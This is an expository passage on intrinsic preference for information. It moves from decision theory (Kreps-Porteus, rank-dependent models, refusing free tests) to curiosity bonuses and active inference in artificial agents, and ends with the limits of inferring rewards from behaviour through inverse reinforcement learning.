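Kreps and Porteus kept expected utility within each stage. In *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998) asked how much of the link between information and risk remains without expected utility. They also dropped *recursivity*, which means valuing a two-stage gamble by first replacing each second-stage gamble with a certain outcome of equal value.

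Grant and colleagues start by comparing a signal, which spreads beliefs around the earlier belief, to a risky gamble, which spreads payments around an average. An agent likes information in general if it never objects to a further spread of beliefs, just as a risk-seeking agent never objects to a further spread of payments. Grant and colleagues prove that liking every signal is equivalent to a substitution property that closely resembles a taste for risk over several goods at once. For smooth preferences, they give a version of this condition in terms of derivatives. Near any two-stage gamble, a smooth preference is approximately a Kreps-Porteus preference with a second function specific to that gamble, and the agent likes all information exactly when all these local functions are convex.

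The result preserves the mathematical form of the Kreps-Porteus account in a much larger family of agents. But an agent that likes information need not obey expected utility, even if recursivity holds, and Grant and colleagues give an example of one that doesn't.

But liking every signal nearly restores expected utility under two of its popular alternatives. In *rank-dependent* models, the agent distorts the probability of doing better than a given payment. A pessimist might square the chance of winning, so that an even chance counts as a quarter. In *betweenness* models, a random mixture of two gambles always ranks between them, which is a weaker requirement than independence. A working-paper version, *Preference for Information* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1996), states that in both kinds of model, if preferences are smooth and the agent likes information, it can depart from the Kreps-Porteus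 model in at most one of the two stages. The result does not extend to quadratic utility, another alternative. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non‐expected Utility Models* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) similarly found that even a weak preference for early resolution makes the recursive forms of both models "almost reduce" to that of Kreps and Porteus.

The ticket example shows the problem with distorting probabilities at both stages. A pessimist with linear utility who squares the chance of the better outcome at each stage values the ticket at 25, whether there is no signal or the agent sees the draw today. The clerk's tip makes the ticket worth 56.25 after good news and 6.25 after bad, but the agent treats the even chance of good news as a quarter, so the ticket with the tip is worth only 18.75. Partial news is worse than none because the agent applies its pessimism twice.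 If the agent instead averages over the clerk's tips in the ordinary way and is pessimistic only about the remaining uncertainty, the ticket is worth 25 with no signal, 31.25 with the tip and 50 with the draw. This agent departs from Kreps-Porteus at one stage and prefers either signal to none.

An observer could learn a good deal about an agent's attitude to risk by finding that it liked *every* signal about its payoff, but very little by finding that it liked one or two. For example, the pessimist that distorts both stages would be indifferent to the draw but would pay to avoid the clerk, so someone who tested it only with the draw would conclude that it didn't care about information at all.

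### Living with a belief

Suspense and hope build up over time, so a two-stage model can capture little of them. *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2020) treats an agent with an unsettled gamble as consuming its current chance of winning, which it enjoys or suffers at every moment until the result arrives. A *random evolving lottery* is a probability distribution over the whole path of these chances.

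As in Kreps and Porteus, the valuation first averages the utility of the final prizes under the current belief at each moment and applies a second function, *v*, to the result. It then combines these values along each path, possibly giving more weight to good moments or to bad ones, and averages over paths. With two periods, this is identical to Kreps-Porteus. With more periods, it distinguishes two ways of liking information. Gul and colleagues call an agent *curious* if it never gains by switching off the news partway, and *information-seeking* if it always prefers to know more at every date. Both require a convex *v*. An information-seeking agent must also value a path by adding up the values of its moments with fixed weights, whereas a merely curious one may care about the path's shape.

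They develop a version in which two moments count extra, the best on the path and the worst. Psychologists had found that people who look back on an experience remember its extremes and neglect its length. The *peak-trough* utility of a gamble is

$$V=\delta_h\,\mathbb{E}[\text{peak}]+\delta_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[\text{trough}]+(1-\delta_h-\delta_\ell)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{weighted sum over the path}]$$

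The weights δₕ and δₗ can be positive or negative. Their effect is easiest to isolate when *v* is a straight line, because the weighted sum is then the same for every signal, since later beliefs average out to the earlier one. The usual ticket has one signal at noon and pays in the evening. Whether the agent sees the draw at noon or nothing until evening, its highest chance of winning along the path (the peak) averages 75 per cent and its lowest (the trough) averages 25. A newspaper might instead name half of the losing tickets and never a winning one. If it doesn't name the agent's ticket, the agent's chance rises to two thirds, and the agent can enjoy the better odds until evening even if it then loses. The average peak rises to 79 per cent and the average trough stays at 25. A newspaper that names half of the winning tickets keeps the average peak at 75 and lowers the average trough to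 21.

An agent with positive weights on both extremes therefore likes the newspaper that names losers, dislikes the one that names winners, and is indifferent to when it sees the draw. Both newspapers are garblings of the draw, so the agent prefers the first newspaper to a more informative signal and avoids the partial news in the second. Its risk attitude cannot explain the difference, since *u* and *v* are both straight lines.

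Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer found some support for this pattern in an experiment they ran with Erkut Ozbay. Subjects picked one of three boxes, one of which held $10, and decided in what order to open them. Opening their own box first told them immediately whether they had won. Opening another box first either revealed that they had lost or raised their chance of winning from one third to one half. About 60 per cent of those with a preference chose to learn gradually in this way. When two of the three boxes held $10, opening another box first either revealed a win or lowered the chance from two thirds to one half, and about 58 per cent of those with a preference opened their own box first. The majorities are modest, but more than two thirds of the subjects had a preference.

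The same weights can explain why investors look at their retirement accounts more often after the market has risen than after it has fallen, a pattern economists call the *ostrich effect*. Further news may bring a new peak after good news, or a new trough after bad news. The value of the next look therefore depends on what earlier looks revealed, and a single number for the agent's curiosity would not capture this dependence.

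Gul and colleagues also describe a case that distinguishes their theory from that of Kreps and Porteus. A patient has a genetic screening on 1 October and will get the result on the afternoon of the 15th. The screening works only in people with a certain blood enzyme. The patient can have the enzyme test on the 8th or on the morning of the 15th, and by itself it reveals nothing about the patient's health. If only beliefs about health matter, as Gul and colleagues assume, the patient doesn't care which day the enzyme test takes place. A Kreps-Porteus patient may care, because the test reveals whether there will be anything to learn from the screening. But a Kreps-Porteus patient who is indifferent about when to have the enzyme test must also be indifferent between learning everything on the 8th and learning everything on the 15th. A patient who wanted the whole result early but didn't care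 when the enzyme test took place would therefore fit the theory of Gul and colleagues and contradict that of Kreps and Porteus.

### Turning down a free test

Some agents outside expected utility also turn down free information that they could use. Suppose a ticket pays 100 with probability three quarters, and the agent can sell it for 30. Half the time, a free test shows that the ticket will win. Otherwise, the test lowers the chance of winning to one half. The agent has linear utility and, like the pessimist above, weights each improvement in payoff by the square of the chance of getting it. This time the agent cares only about the overall probability of each payment, so it satisfies the reduction assumption.

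Without the test, the agent values the ticket at 56.25 and keeps it. If it takes the test and the odds turn out to be even, it values the ticket at only 25 and sells it for 30. Taking the test therefore amounts to an even chance of 100 or 30, which the agent values at 30 plus a quarter of the remaining 70, or 47.5. This is less than 56.25, so the agent refuses the test, even though the test is free and could change what it does.

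The agent would not need to refuse the test if it could commit to keeping the ticket whatever the result. It refuses because it foresees that the result would make it want a sale it doesn't want now. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that any violation of independence leads to some situation of this kind. An agent that violates independence prefers one gamble to another when it faces them alone, but reverses that preference when the same third prospect is mixed into both. It will decline free news about which part of the mixture it will face.

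An expected-utility agent with square-root utility has the same certainty equivalent as the pessimist for every ticket that pays 100 or nothing. Both value the ticket at 56.25 when the chance of winning is three quarters and at 25 when it is one half. Both would also sell for 30 if the odds turned out to be even. But the expected-utility agent wants the free test, which raises the value of its position from 56.25 to about 59.9, while the pessimist would avoid it. An agent's valuations of simple gambles are therefore not enough to predict whether it will look, even when looking is useful.

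The pessimist refuses the test because of the later choice of whether to sell, not because it has an intrinsic preference against information. If it could not sell, the ticket would be worth 56.25 with or without the test. An observer who saw only the refusal might well mistake it for an intrinsic preference.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, who developed a theory of rational choice in which agents weight risk in this way, defends such refusals. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that more evidence is sometimes not worth having because the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. In the example, the test leads the agent to sell a ticket that would have won one time in four. Wakker instead offered his proof as a reason to accept independence. He thought that rational agents should always welcome free information, and that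 anyone with other reasons to avoid it, such as fear or a wish to escape responsibility, should include those reasons in the description of the outcomes.

Several replies narrow the dispute. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) proves that *perfect* information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. The pessimist is consistent with this result. If it could see the draw for free, it would keep a winning ticket and sell a losing one, and it values that prospect at about 69.4. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's argument needs a single chance event that affects both gambles. If a separate die settles each gamble, the agent may want to know how both dice fell. In the same commentaries, Irving LaValle accepted Wakker's argument and concluded that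 an agent that violates independence should fix a complete plan in advance, but for a decision of any size that means listing everything in its future that could matter to it.

Good's theorem also depends on assumptions other than independence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, under the plausible decision theories for such agents. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. To accommodate the pessimist's preferences, it would have to let the utility of a payment depend on the gamble that produced it, because an expected-utility agent with fixed utilities for payments never refuses a free test. This moves the attitude to risk into the description of what the agent gets, much as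 one can rescue the usefulness view by counting a night without suspense as part of the payoff.

David Kelsey, in a comment published with Sobel's, raised a harder case for Wakker. Someone learns that they may carry a gene that would kill them at around 40, and they decline the test because they don't want to live for years knowing they will die young. They might decline even if the result could not affect any of their choices. Kelsey asked whether that was irrational, as Wakker's argument seemed to require. Wakker replied that they ought to be indifferent if the knowledge changed neither their actions nor their utility, but he suspected that in Kelsey's story the knowledge itself changed how good their life would be.

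## The view that information can be a goal in itself, and agents built that way

Wakker would count the burden of knowing about a fatal gene as part of the outcome, and designers of artificial agents can do the same with knowledge that they want an agent to like. They give the agent one number to maximise, with a part for payoffs and a part for learning:

$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}[u]+\lambda\times\text{expected information gain}$$

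The weight λ is how much utility the agent will give up for one more unit of information. If λ is above zero, the agent has an intrinsic information preference because its designer wrote one into its objective.

### Counting in bits

*Information gain* is the expected distance between an agent's beliefs before and after a signal. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares the two probabilities of each state on a logarithmic scale:

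$$I(\sigma)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{P(\theta\mid s)}{P(\theta)}$$

The inner sum is the divergence after a particular result *s*, and the outer sum averages over results. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, the amount an agent learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when it thought both answers equally likely. Seeing the draw moves the agent's belief in a win from one half to one or zero, and either way the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The clerk's tip leaves the agent only three-quarters confident, so it yields 0.19 bits.

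| Signal | Information gain | Instrumental value if the agent can swap the ticket for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The draw | 1 bit | 25 |
| The newspaper that names half of the winning tickets | 0.31 bits | 12.5 |
| The clerk's tip | 0.19 bits | 12.5 |
| A second clerk's tip, after the first | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| A coin toss unrelated to the ticket | 1 bit | 0 |

The two columns rank the signals differently. A risk-neutral agent with λ = 10 would pay up to 35 for the draw if it could swap, and 10 if it couldn't. Unlike a Kreps-Porteus agent, it would also pay 10 to see the unrelated coin, if it keeps beliefs about that coin. Information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. The draw yields one bit whether the prize is 100 or 1, whereas the Kreps-Porteus agent that squares its averages would pay a hundredth as much for early news about the smaller prize.

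All these prices assume that the agent counts only what it learns today. Tomorrow's payment will reveal the draw anyway, so an agent that gives tomorrow's information equal weight gains one bit whether or not it looks today, and would pay nothing for early news. It would also value the ticket at 60, because the ticket pays 50 on average and provides one bit worth 10. It would refuse to sell for a sure 55 if selling meant never learning the result. An observer who measured its certainty equivalent would call it risk-seeking, although its utility for money is linear.

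### Agents that seek only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed agents with no payoffs at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two versions. Both borrow their beliefs from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. AIXI maximises reward. Orseau's *entropy-seeking* agent maximises the unpredictability of what it will observe, and his *information-seeking* agent, a later design with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, maximises what it will learn about which environment it is in. In simplified notation, their objectives are

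$$V_{\text{entropy}}=-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e)\qquad\qquad V_{\text{information}}=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here *e* is a possible sequence of observations, ν(*e*) is its probability in environment ν, *w*ᵥ is the agent's degree of belief that it is in that environment, and ξ(*e*) is the agent's overall forecast, which averages ν(*e*) across environments, weighted by those beliefs. *Entropy* is the standard measure of unpredictability, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The entropy-seeking total exceeds the information-seeking total by the noise, which is the average entropy that would remain if the agent already knew its environment.

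When both agents toss a coin they know to be fair, every hypothesis they hold gives heads a probability of one half. ν and ξ are therefore equal, the logarithm in the information-seeking formula is zero, and the information-seeking agent scores zero. The entropy-seeking agent scores one bit per toss and will keep tossing forever.

Now suppose the coin lands on one side three times in four, but the agents don't know which side. The information-seeking agent expects 0.19 bits from the first toss and 0.14 from the second. Its expected total can never exceed one bit, because it started with only one bit of uncertainty about the coin. The entropy-seeking agent expects a full bit from the first toss and still expects about 0.81 bits from each toss long after it has learned which side is favored.

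The unrelated coin in the earlier table was worth one bit because it had already landed, so the agent was unsure of a fact. Future tosses of a fair coin are worth nothing only because the agent's hypotheses treat them as chance. If the designer supplied a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of heads and tails, each toss would rule out half of those remaining, and the information-seeking agent would value the coin as much as the entropy-seeking agent does. What counts as knowledge therefore depends on the list of hypotheses as well as the objective.

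Leike and Hutter report that in environments without randomness, the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually do as well as possible by their own standards, and the information-seeking agent also learns what would have followed from actions it never took. The two behave differently when there is randomness. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) programmed approximate versions of them to explore small grid mazes. The entropy-seeking agents got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. Although there was a finite amount to learn, one information-seeking agent was still exploring long after it had visited every square it could reach, because it was not yet certain whether each square contained the maze's reward dispenser.

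### Rewarding surprise

Engineers ran into the noise problem with simpler methods called *exploration bonuses*, which add to the task reward during training for novelty, surprise or information gain. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward an agent for experiences that its own model predicted badly, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a version called Curiosity in 2017. In their system, one network reduces each observation to a few features. It learns which features to keep by predicting the agent's last action from the observations before and after it, so it tends to drop anything the agent can't influence. Another network predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action, and the agent's bonus is the squared error of that prediction. Both networks keep learning, so the agent should stop getting a bonus in familiar places.

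*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reviews how giving agents a bonus for prediction error went wrong. If one of the agent's actions switches a television to a random picture, the prediction error stays high however long the agent watches, and the best way to collect the bonus is to keep changing channels. This "noisy TV" problem is the same one an entropy-seeking agent has with a fair coin. Rewarding accurate predictions instead leads to the opposite failure, in which the agent sits in front of a blank wall.

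In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tried to fix this with *random network distillation*. The agent's network predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network applied to the current observation, instead of predicting what comes next. Its error falls with repeated visits, so it gives a rough measure of how often the agent has seen an observation. A television that flips among a few pictures soon stops attracting the agent. But as Lidayan and colleagues point out, a television with endless new pictures would still attract it, and the agent may miss a new route between two familiar places.

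Other designers returned to information gain, which they often estimate by training several networks on the same experience and measuring how much the networks' predictions differ. After enough tosses of a fair coin, the networks agree that the chance of heads is one half, and the bonus fades. The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses this method. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. Lidayan and colleagues accept that information gain has guided exploration successfully, but warn that it can distract an agent whose surroundings are full of learnable facts that don't matter to its task.

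### Expected free energy

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, puts information gain into the objective from the start. An active-inference agent has no separate utility function. Its goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, which assigns high probability to whatever the agent should bring about. The agent prefers plans with a low *expected free energy*:

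$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(x\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)\big],\qquad \tilde p(o,x)=\tilde p(o)\,q(x\mid o,\pi)$$

Here π is a plan, *x* the hidden state of the world, *o* the observation, *q* the agent's own predictions, and *p̃*(*o*) the distribution that encodes its goals.

This definition reveals little about how the agent will behave, so researchers usually rewrite it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, treat this version as the most important:

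$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{extrinsic value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(x\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(x\mid\pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Extrinsic value is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Epistemic value is the expected information gain about the hidden state. Since both have minus signs, an agent that minimises *G* pursues both. Other researchers write

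$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H[p(o\mid x)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where *H* is entropy, so that ambiguity is the noise the agent expects in its observations.

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows in a few lines that the two versions are the same quantity. The probability of a state and an observation together can be factored in two ways, as *p*(*o*|*x*)*q*(*x*|π) or as *q*(*o*|π)*q*(*x*|*o*,π). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

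$$\ln q(x\mid\pi)-\ln q(x\mid o,\pi)=\ln q(o\mid\pi)-\ln p(o\mid x)$$

The left side averages to minus the epistemic value. Replacing it with the right side and grouping ln *q*(*o*|π) with the agent's preferences gives the risk and ambiguity terms.

The ticket makes this concrete. Suppose that the agent may see the word "win", the word "lose" or a blank, and that its preferences give each a probability of one third. It can look at nothing, ask someone who guesses at random, ask the clerk or see the draw. In bits, the terms are:

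| | Extrinsic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at nothing | −1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Ask the guesser | −1.585 | 0 | 0.585 | 1 | 1.585 |
| Ask the clerk | −1.585 | 0.189 | 0.585 | 0.811 | 1.396 |
| See the draw | −1.585 | 1 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.585 |

The draw scores exactly one bit better than looking at nothing in both versions. That bit is information in the extrinsic-epistemic version and a reduction in risk in the risk-ambiguity version.

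In this literature, "risk" means the divergence of what an agent predicts from what it prefers, not how it ranks a gamble against a sure amount. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also defines risk this way, but over states instead of observations. An agent can lower this kind of risk by gambling. Suppose that its preferences give "win" a probability of 0.9 and "lose" 0.1, and that it must choose between a certain win and a ticket that wins nine times in ten. The ticket's outcome probabilities match the agent's preferences exactly, so *G* is zero for the ticket and 0.152 for the certain win. The agent therefore takes the ticket, which no ordinary risk attitude could explain, because the ticket gives a smaller chance of the same prize.

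### Whether the split is a fact about the agent

The agent's choice of the uncertain ticket has two equally correct explanations. In the extrinsic-epistemic version, the agent gives up 0.317 bits of extrinsic value for 0.469 bits of information. In the risk-ambiguity version, it matches a target distribution, and the explanation does not involve information.

Corva traces the epistemic term, expected information gain, to both risk and ambiguity. Expected information gain equals the entropy of the observation minus the noise in it. Risk contains that entropy with a minus sign, and ambiguity is the noise. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) use a third arrangement, in which the terms that reward information become part of the agent's model of the world. Their version of *G* also separates information about hidden states from *novelty*, which is information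 about the model's fixed parameters.

How much of *G* to call curiosity is therefore a choice of notation. Both versions give every plan the same total, so the agent's behavior can't show which is right. But an agent with the information term behaves differently from one without it. Deleting epistemic value leaves an agent that is indifferent among all four rows of the table. Deleting ambiguity leaves one that values the guesser and the draw equally, and both above looking at nothing. With evenly spread preferences, that agent is exactly Orseau's entropy-seeker. An engineer who drops or reweights a term therefore builds a new agent, and the version the engineer started from determines which one.

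Expected free energy also fixes λ at one, so a designer who wants a less curious agent has to sharpen its preferences instead. Each bit of information then counts for less relative to those preferences.

Some designs link information and risk in substance, not just in notation. The robot planner in *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) distorts probabilities when it estimates the danger of a path, much as the pessimist did with the ticket. It also applies the same family of distortions to its beliefs about hazards before it computes information gain. Changing the distortion could change both how much danger the robot accepts and which places it rates as informative.

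An information term in the objective does not guarantee curious behaviour either. Magnus Koudahl, Wouter Kouw and Bert de Vries proved in 2021 that expected free energy produces no exploration in *linear-Gaussian* agents, a standard class whose models combine straight-line relations with bell-shaped noise. If actions only shift the predicted state and the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, every action yields the same information, so the term can't affect the choice. Corva gives an example in which only the noise changes. Staying at position 0 and moving to position 2 are equally informative when the noise is constant, but when it grows with distance from 0, staying yields 0.55 *nats* of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and moving yields 0.17.

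Corva then put two agents in a T-shaped maze with a cue that showed where the reward was. They had the same objective, but only one of them modelled the cue as clearer from nearby. Both headed towards the cue because it was in the arm they already favoured. The agent with the better sensor model read the cue and crossed to the other arm, while the other agent stayed. The agents differed in their beliefs about their sensors, but someone comparing their behaviour might conclude that only one of them valued information.

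### Where the information term comes from

Advocates of active inference have argued that curiosity follows from a more basic principle. On this view, living things survive by minimising *variational free energy*, a measure of how badly their beliefs account for what they currently observe. Because they must also act for the future, they minimise expected free energy, which includes the epistemic term. If this were right, designers would not need to add curiosity separately.

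Millidge and colleagues dispute the step from variational free energy, which concerns present observations, to expected free energy, which concerns future ones. Variational free energy includes a penalty for beliefs that move far from where they started, which discourages an agent from reading too much into one observation. They derive what they consider the natural extension to future observations, and it discourages exploration because it penalizes plans that would change the agent's beliefs. Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy. On their analysis, then, a designer has to add the epistemic term, just as an engineer adds a bonus. They propose a different objective, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, which keeps an epistemic term and has a clearer justification. But this objective is still a chosen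 starting point, and an agent built on a different one would not be making a mistake.

The epistemic term has also proved hard to implement. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network agents to move shapes around a screen. The agents that maximised reward solved the task. One that minimised expected free energy seems to have chosen "down" every time and become expert at predicting the result. The epistemic term, as implemented, favoured predictions that closely matched the agent's later beliefs, and the agent could achieve this by repeating one action. This is the same problem as the blank wall. Champion and colleagues concluded that the right form of the term was an open question. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) examined JEPA-type world models, which predict a compressed description of what comes next,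 and reported that none of them computes the information gain about hidden states.

### Bonuses that correct a mistake

Lidayan and colleagues offer a rival account of what many of these bonuses do. They describe learning as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP, in which everything the agent has observed is part of its current situation. An agent that plans this way takes into account how its beliefs may change and what it would then do. Its expected reward already includes the instrumental value of information, so it needs no bonus.

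Planning like this usually takes far too much computation. Common algorithms, such as Q-learning and policy gradients, act as if the agent's beliefs will never change. Lidayan and colleagues call these algorithms certainty-equivalent, an engineering term unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per meal. It can crawl to a bush that has better food one time in ten, but the trip reduces its reward by 5. An agent with fixed beliefs rates the trip as though it would stay at the bush even if the bush were empty, while a better planner would account for going back to the weed in that case.

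The same mistake makes looking at the draw seem worthless to an agent that can swap its ticket for 50. If the agent assumes that it will still think the odds are even after looking, it expects 50 whether it looks or not. Looking is really worth 25, so a bonus of 25 per bit would replace the calculation the agent can't do and lead it to look exactly when it should. But if the agent can't swap, the same bonus makes it pay up to 25 for information it can't use. Whether the bonus corrects an error or adds a goal depends on the situation as well as on the formula.

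Nuijten and de Vries's maze gives some support to this reading. A cue shows which of two squares gives a reward of 1 and which gives −1, while a safe route gives 0.33. Visiting the cue is therefore worthwhile for the reward alone. Yet planners without an epistemic term didn't seek it out, even though they could represent later actions that depended on what they found. Planners with an epistemic term but without that ability couldn't use the cue reliably. Only planners with both solved the maze. For these planners, valuing information in itself made up for a failure to value it fully as a means to reward.

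### When a bonus creates a new goal

Lidayan and colleagues also prove which bonuses are harmless. Let φ(*h*) be any score for the agent's history *h*, such as how much it knows, and let γ be the *discount factor*, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. (This φ is unrelated to the Kreps-Porteus function.) A bonus is guaranteed never to change the best way of learning if and only if it has the form

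$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\varphi(h_t)-\varphi(h_{t-1})$$

Each score enters the discounted total twice with opposite signs, once when the agent reaches a history and once when it leaves. Everything cancels except the score at the start, which the agent can't affect. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, its result affects nothing, and the agent can see it only by lifting the cup. Let φ be minus the number of bits the agent doesn't know, and let γ be 0.9. Lifting the cup takes φ from −1 to 0 and earns a bonus of 1. Leaving it alone earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 on every step, and the discounted sum of those bonuses is also 1. The agent gains nothing overall by looking, so it won't pay a fee to do so. Plain information gain, by contrast, gives 1 for lifting the cup and nothing for leaving it, so the agent will pay.

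Lidayan and colleagues note that plain information gain has the harmless form when γ is 1. But the cancellation is then incomplete, because their calculation for a limited number of steps leaves the final score in the total, with a weight that vanishes only if the future is discounted. The agent can raise that final score by learning things it doesn't need.

A bonus that does change the best policy may change it only temporarily. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if φ never falls during training and has an upper limit, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task, because there is less and less bonus left to collect. They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far made the agent try more levers, and it still settled on the rewarded one. A bonus for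 variety in the last ten pulls never ran out, and the agent kept leaving the rewarded lever to pull others.

When a world has a limited amount to learn, information gain behaves like the count of levers. Prediction error behaves like the bonus for variety when the agent is watching a noisy television. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting Curiosity into two harmless parts. One is for reaching unfamiliar states, and the other is for the best accuracy the agent's model has yet achieved on a fixed set of examples, which watching random pictures can't raise indefinitely.

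A designer may add a bonus even when an agent does not undervalue information, to get more exploration than the agent's beliefs and preference for earlier reward would justify. AIXI foresees its own learning, and in principle it values information correctly given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter explain that it still explores too little to be sure of finding the best policy, because it gives more weight to present reward than to future reward. Lattimore's agent BayesExp seeks only information in bursts, whenever the information available exceeds a threshold, and otherwise maximises reward. The threshold falls towards zero, but the bursts become so rare that the average loss of reward vanishes in the long run.

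These guarantees apply to the policy that maximises the reward, and training may end well before the agent reaches that policy. The finished agent may therefore keep a habit of looking that a bonus encouraged early in training, even though the bonus was harmless in theory.

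## The view that behaviour cannot settle the question, and the tests that could

An engineer who inherits a trained agent may not know which bonuses its training included, and must then judge the agent by its behaviour alone. Sceptics think that behaviour is not enough to show whether the agent wants information for its own sake.

Suppose that training only ever offered the agent the result of a draw while it could still swap its ticket for 50, which made the result worth 25, and that the price was always 10 or 40. Agent X values only usefulness, so it will pay up to 25. Agent Y adds a fixed 8 for knowing the result, so it will pay up to 33. Both buy at 10 and refuse at 40, so their training records would look the same however long training ran. They behave differently when offered a result they cannot act on for 5, which Y buys and X refuses.

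The record fits many other agents too. Any agent whose highest price lies between 10 and 40 would have produced it, so the extra value of knowing could be anything from −15 to 15. An agent near the bottom of that range would pay to avoid an unusable draw. The record also fits the risk-averse agent with square-root utility, which pays at most 21.9 and has no taste for knowing. An offer at 30 would separate X from Y, but it would not identify Y, because the Kreps-Porteus agent that squares its averages would also accept. That agent's liking for early resolution raises its highest price to 31.7.

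This matters to a designer only if the offers will change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past behaviour may not hold after a change of policy. Only someone who knows an agent's actual rewards can predict what it will do under new rules.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

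*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its policy. It needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent turns reward into action. The simplest model is that the agent always takes the best action available.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that comes from how we write rewards down from ambiguity that comes from too few observations. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change an agent's behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, since it makes all policies equally good. No experiment can remove these ambiguities, but they are mostly harmless. The second kind is like the case of X and Y. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square *x*. Perhaps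 only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is a little rewarding too, and the agent visits it whenever it lies on a shortest route. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls would show whether *y* is rewarding.

An agent that makes mistakes is easier to read than one that never does, because the frequency of each mistake reveals how much it costs the agent. Cao and colleagues study agents of this kind, which take every action sometimes and better actions more often. They prove that a policy π fits every reward function of the form

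$$r(s,a)=\eta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state, γ the discount factor and η the amount of noise in the agent's choices. The function *v* gives the value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely. Counting unknowns shows why. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *nk* entries. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

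The last two terms of the formula have the same form as the harmless bonuses of Lidayan and colleagues, with φ equal to −*v*. An observer can therefore never tell whether a noisy agent of this kind has such a bonus for knowing. The sceptic is right about this case, but it matters little, because the bonus does not change what the agent does while its discount factor stays the same.

A worse ambiguity arises when rewards can also depend on how an action turns out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer of a noisy agent cannot detect whether reward has been moved from one possible result of an action to another if the average stays the same. Suppose that one agent gets 8 from seeing the result of its ticket's draw, win or lose, and another gets 16 from seeing a win and nothing from seeing a loss. With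 even odds, looking is worth an average of 8 to both. The first agent likes knowing the result and the second likes good news, but they will behave identically as long as the odds stay even.

If the ticket wins only one time in ten, looking is still worth 8 to the first agent but only 1.6 to the second. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this failure. If the probabilities in a new environment differ at all from those in the old one, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly will lead to the wrong policies in the new one, and a small change in the probabilities does not guarantee a small error. The result describes the worst case among all the rewards that fit, so an observer with good reasons to rule out the stranger ones may do much better.

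### When the observer is wrong about patience or risk

These results assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate also study how errors in that model affect the inferred reward. If the observer assumes that the agent chooses better actions exponentially more often, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly even when the observer misjudges the amount of noise. But even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the ranking wrong.

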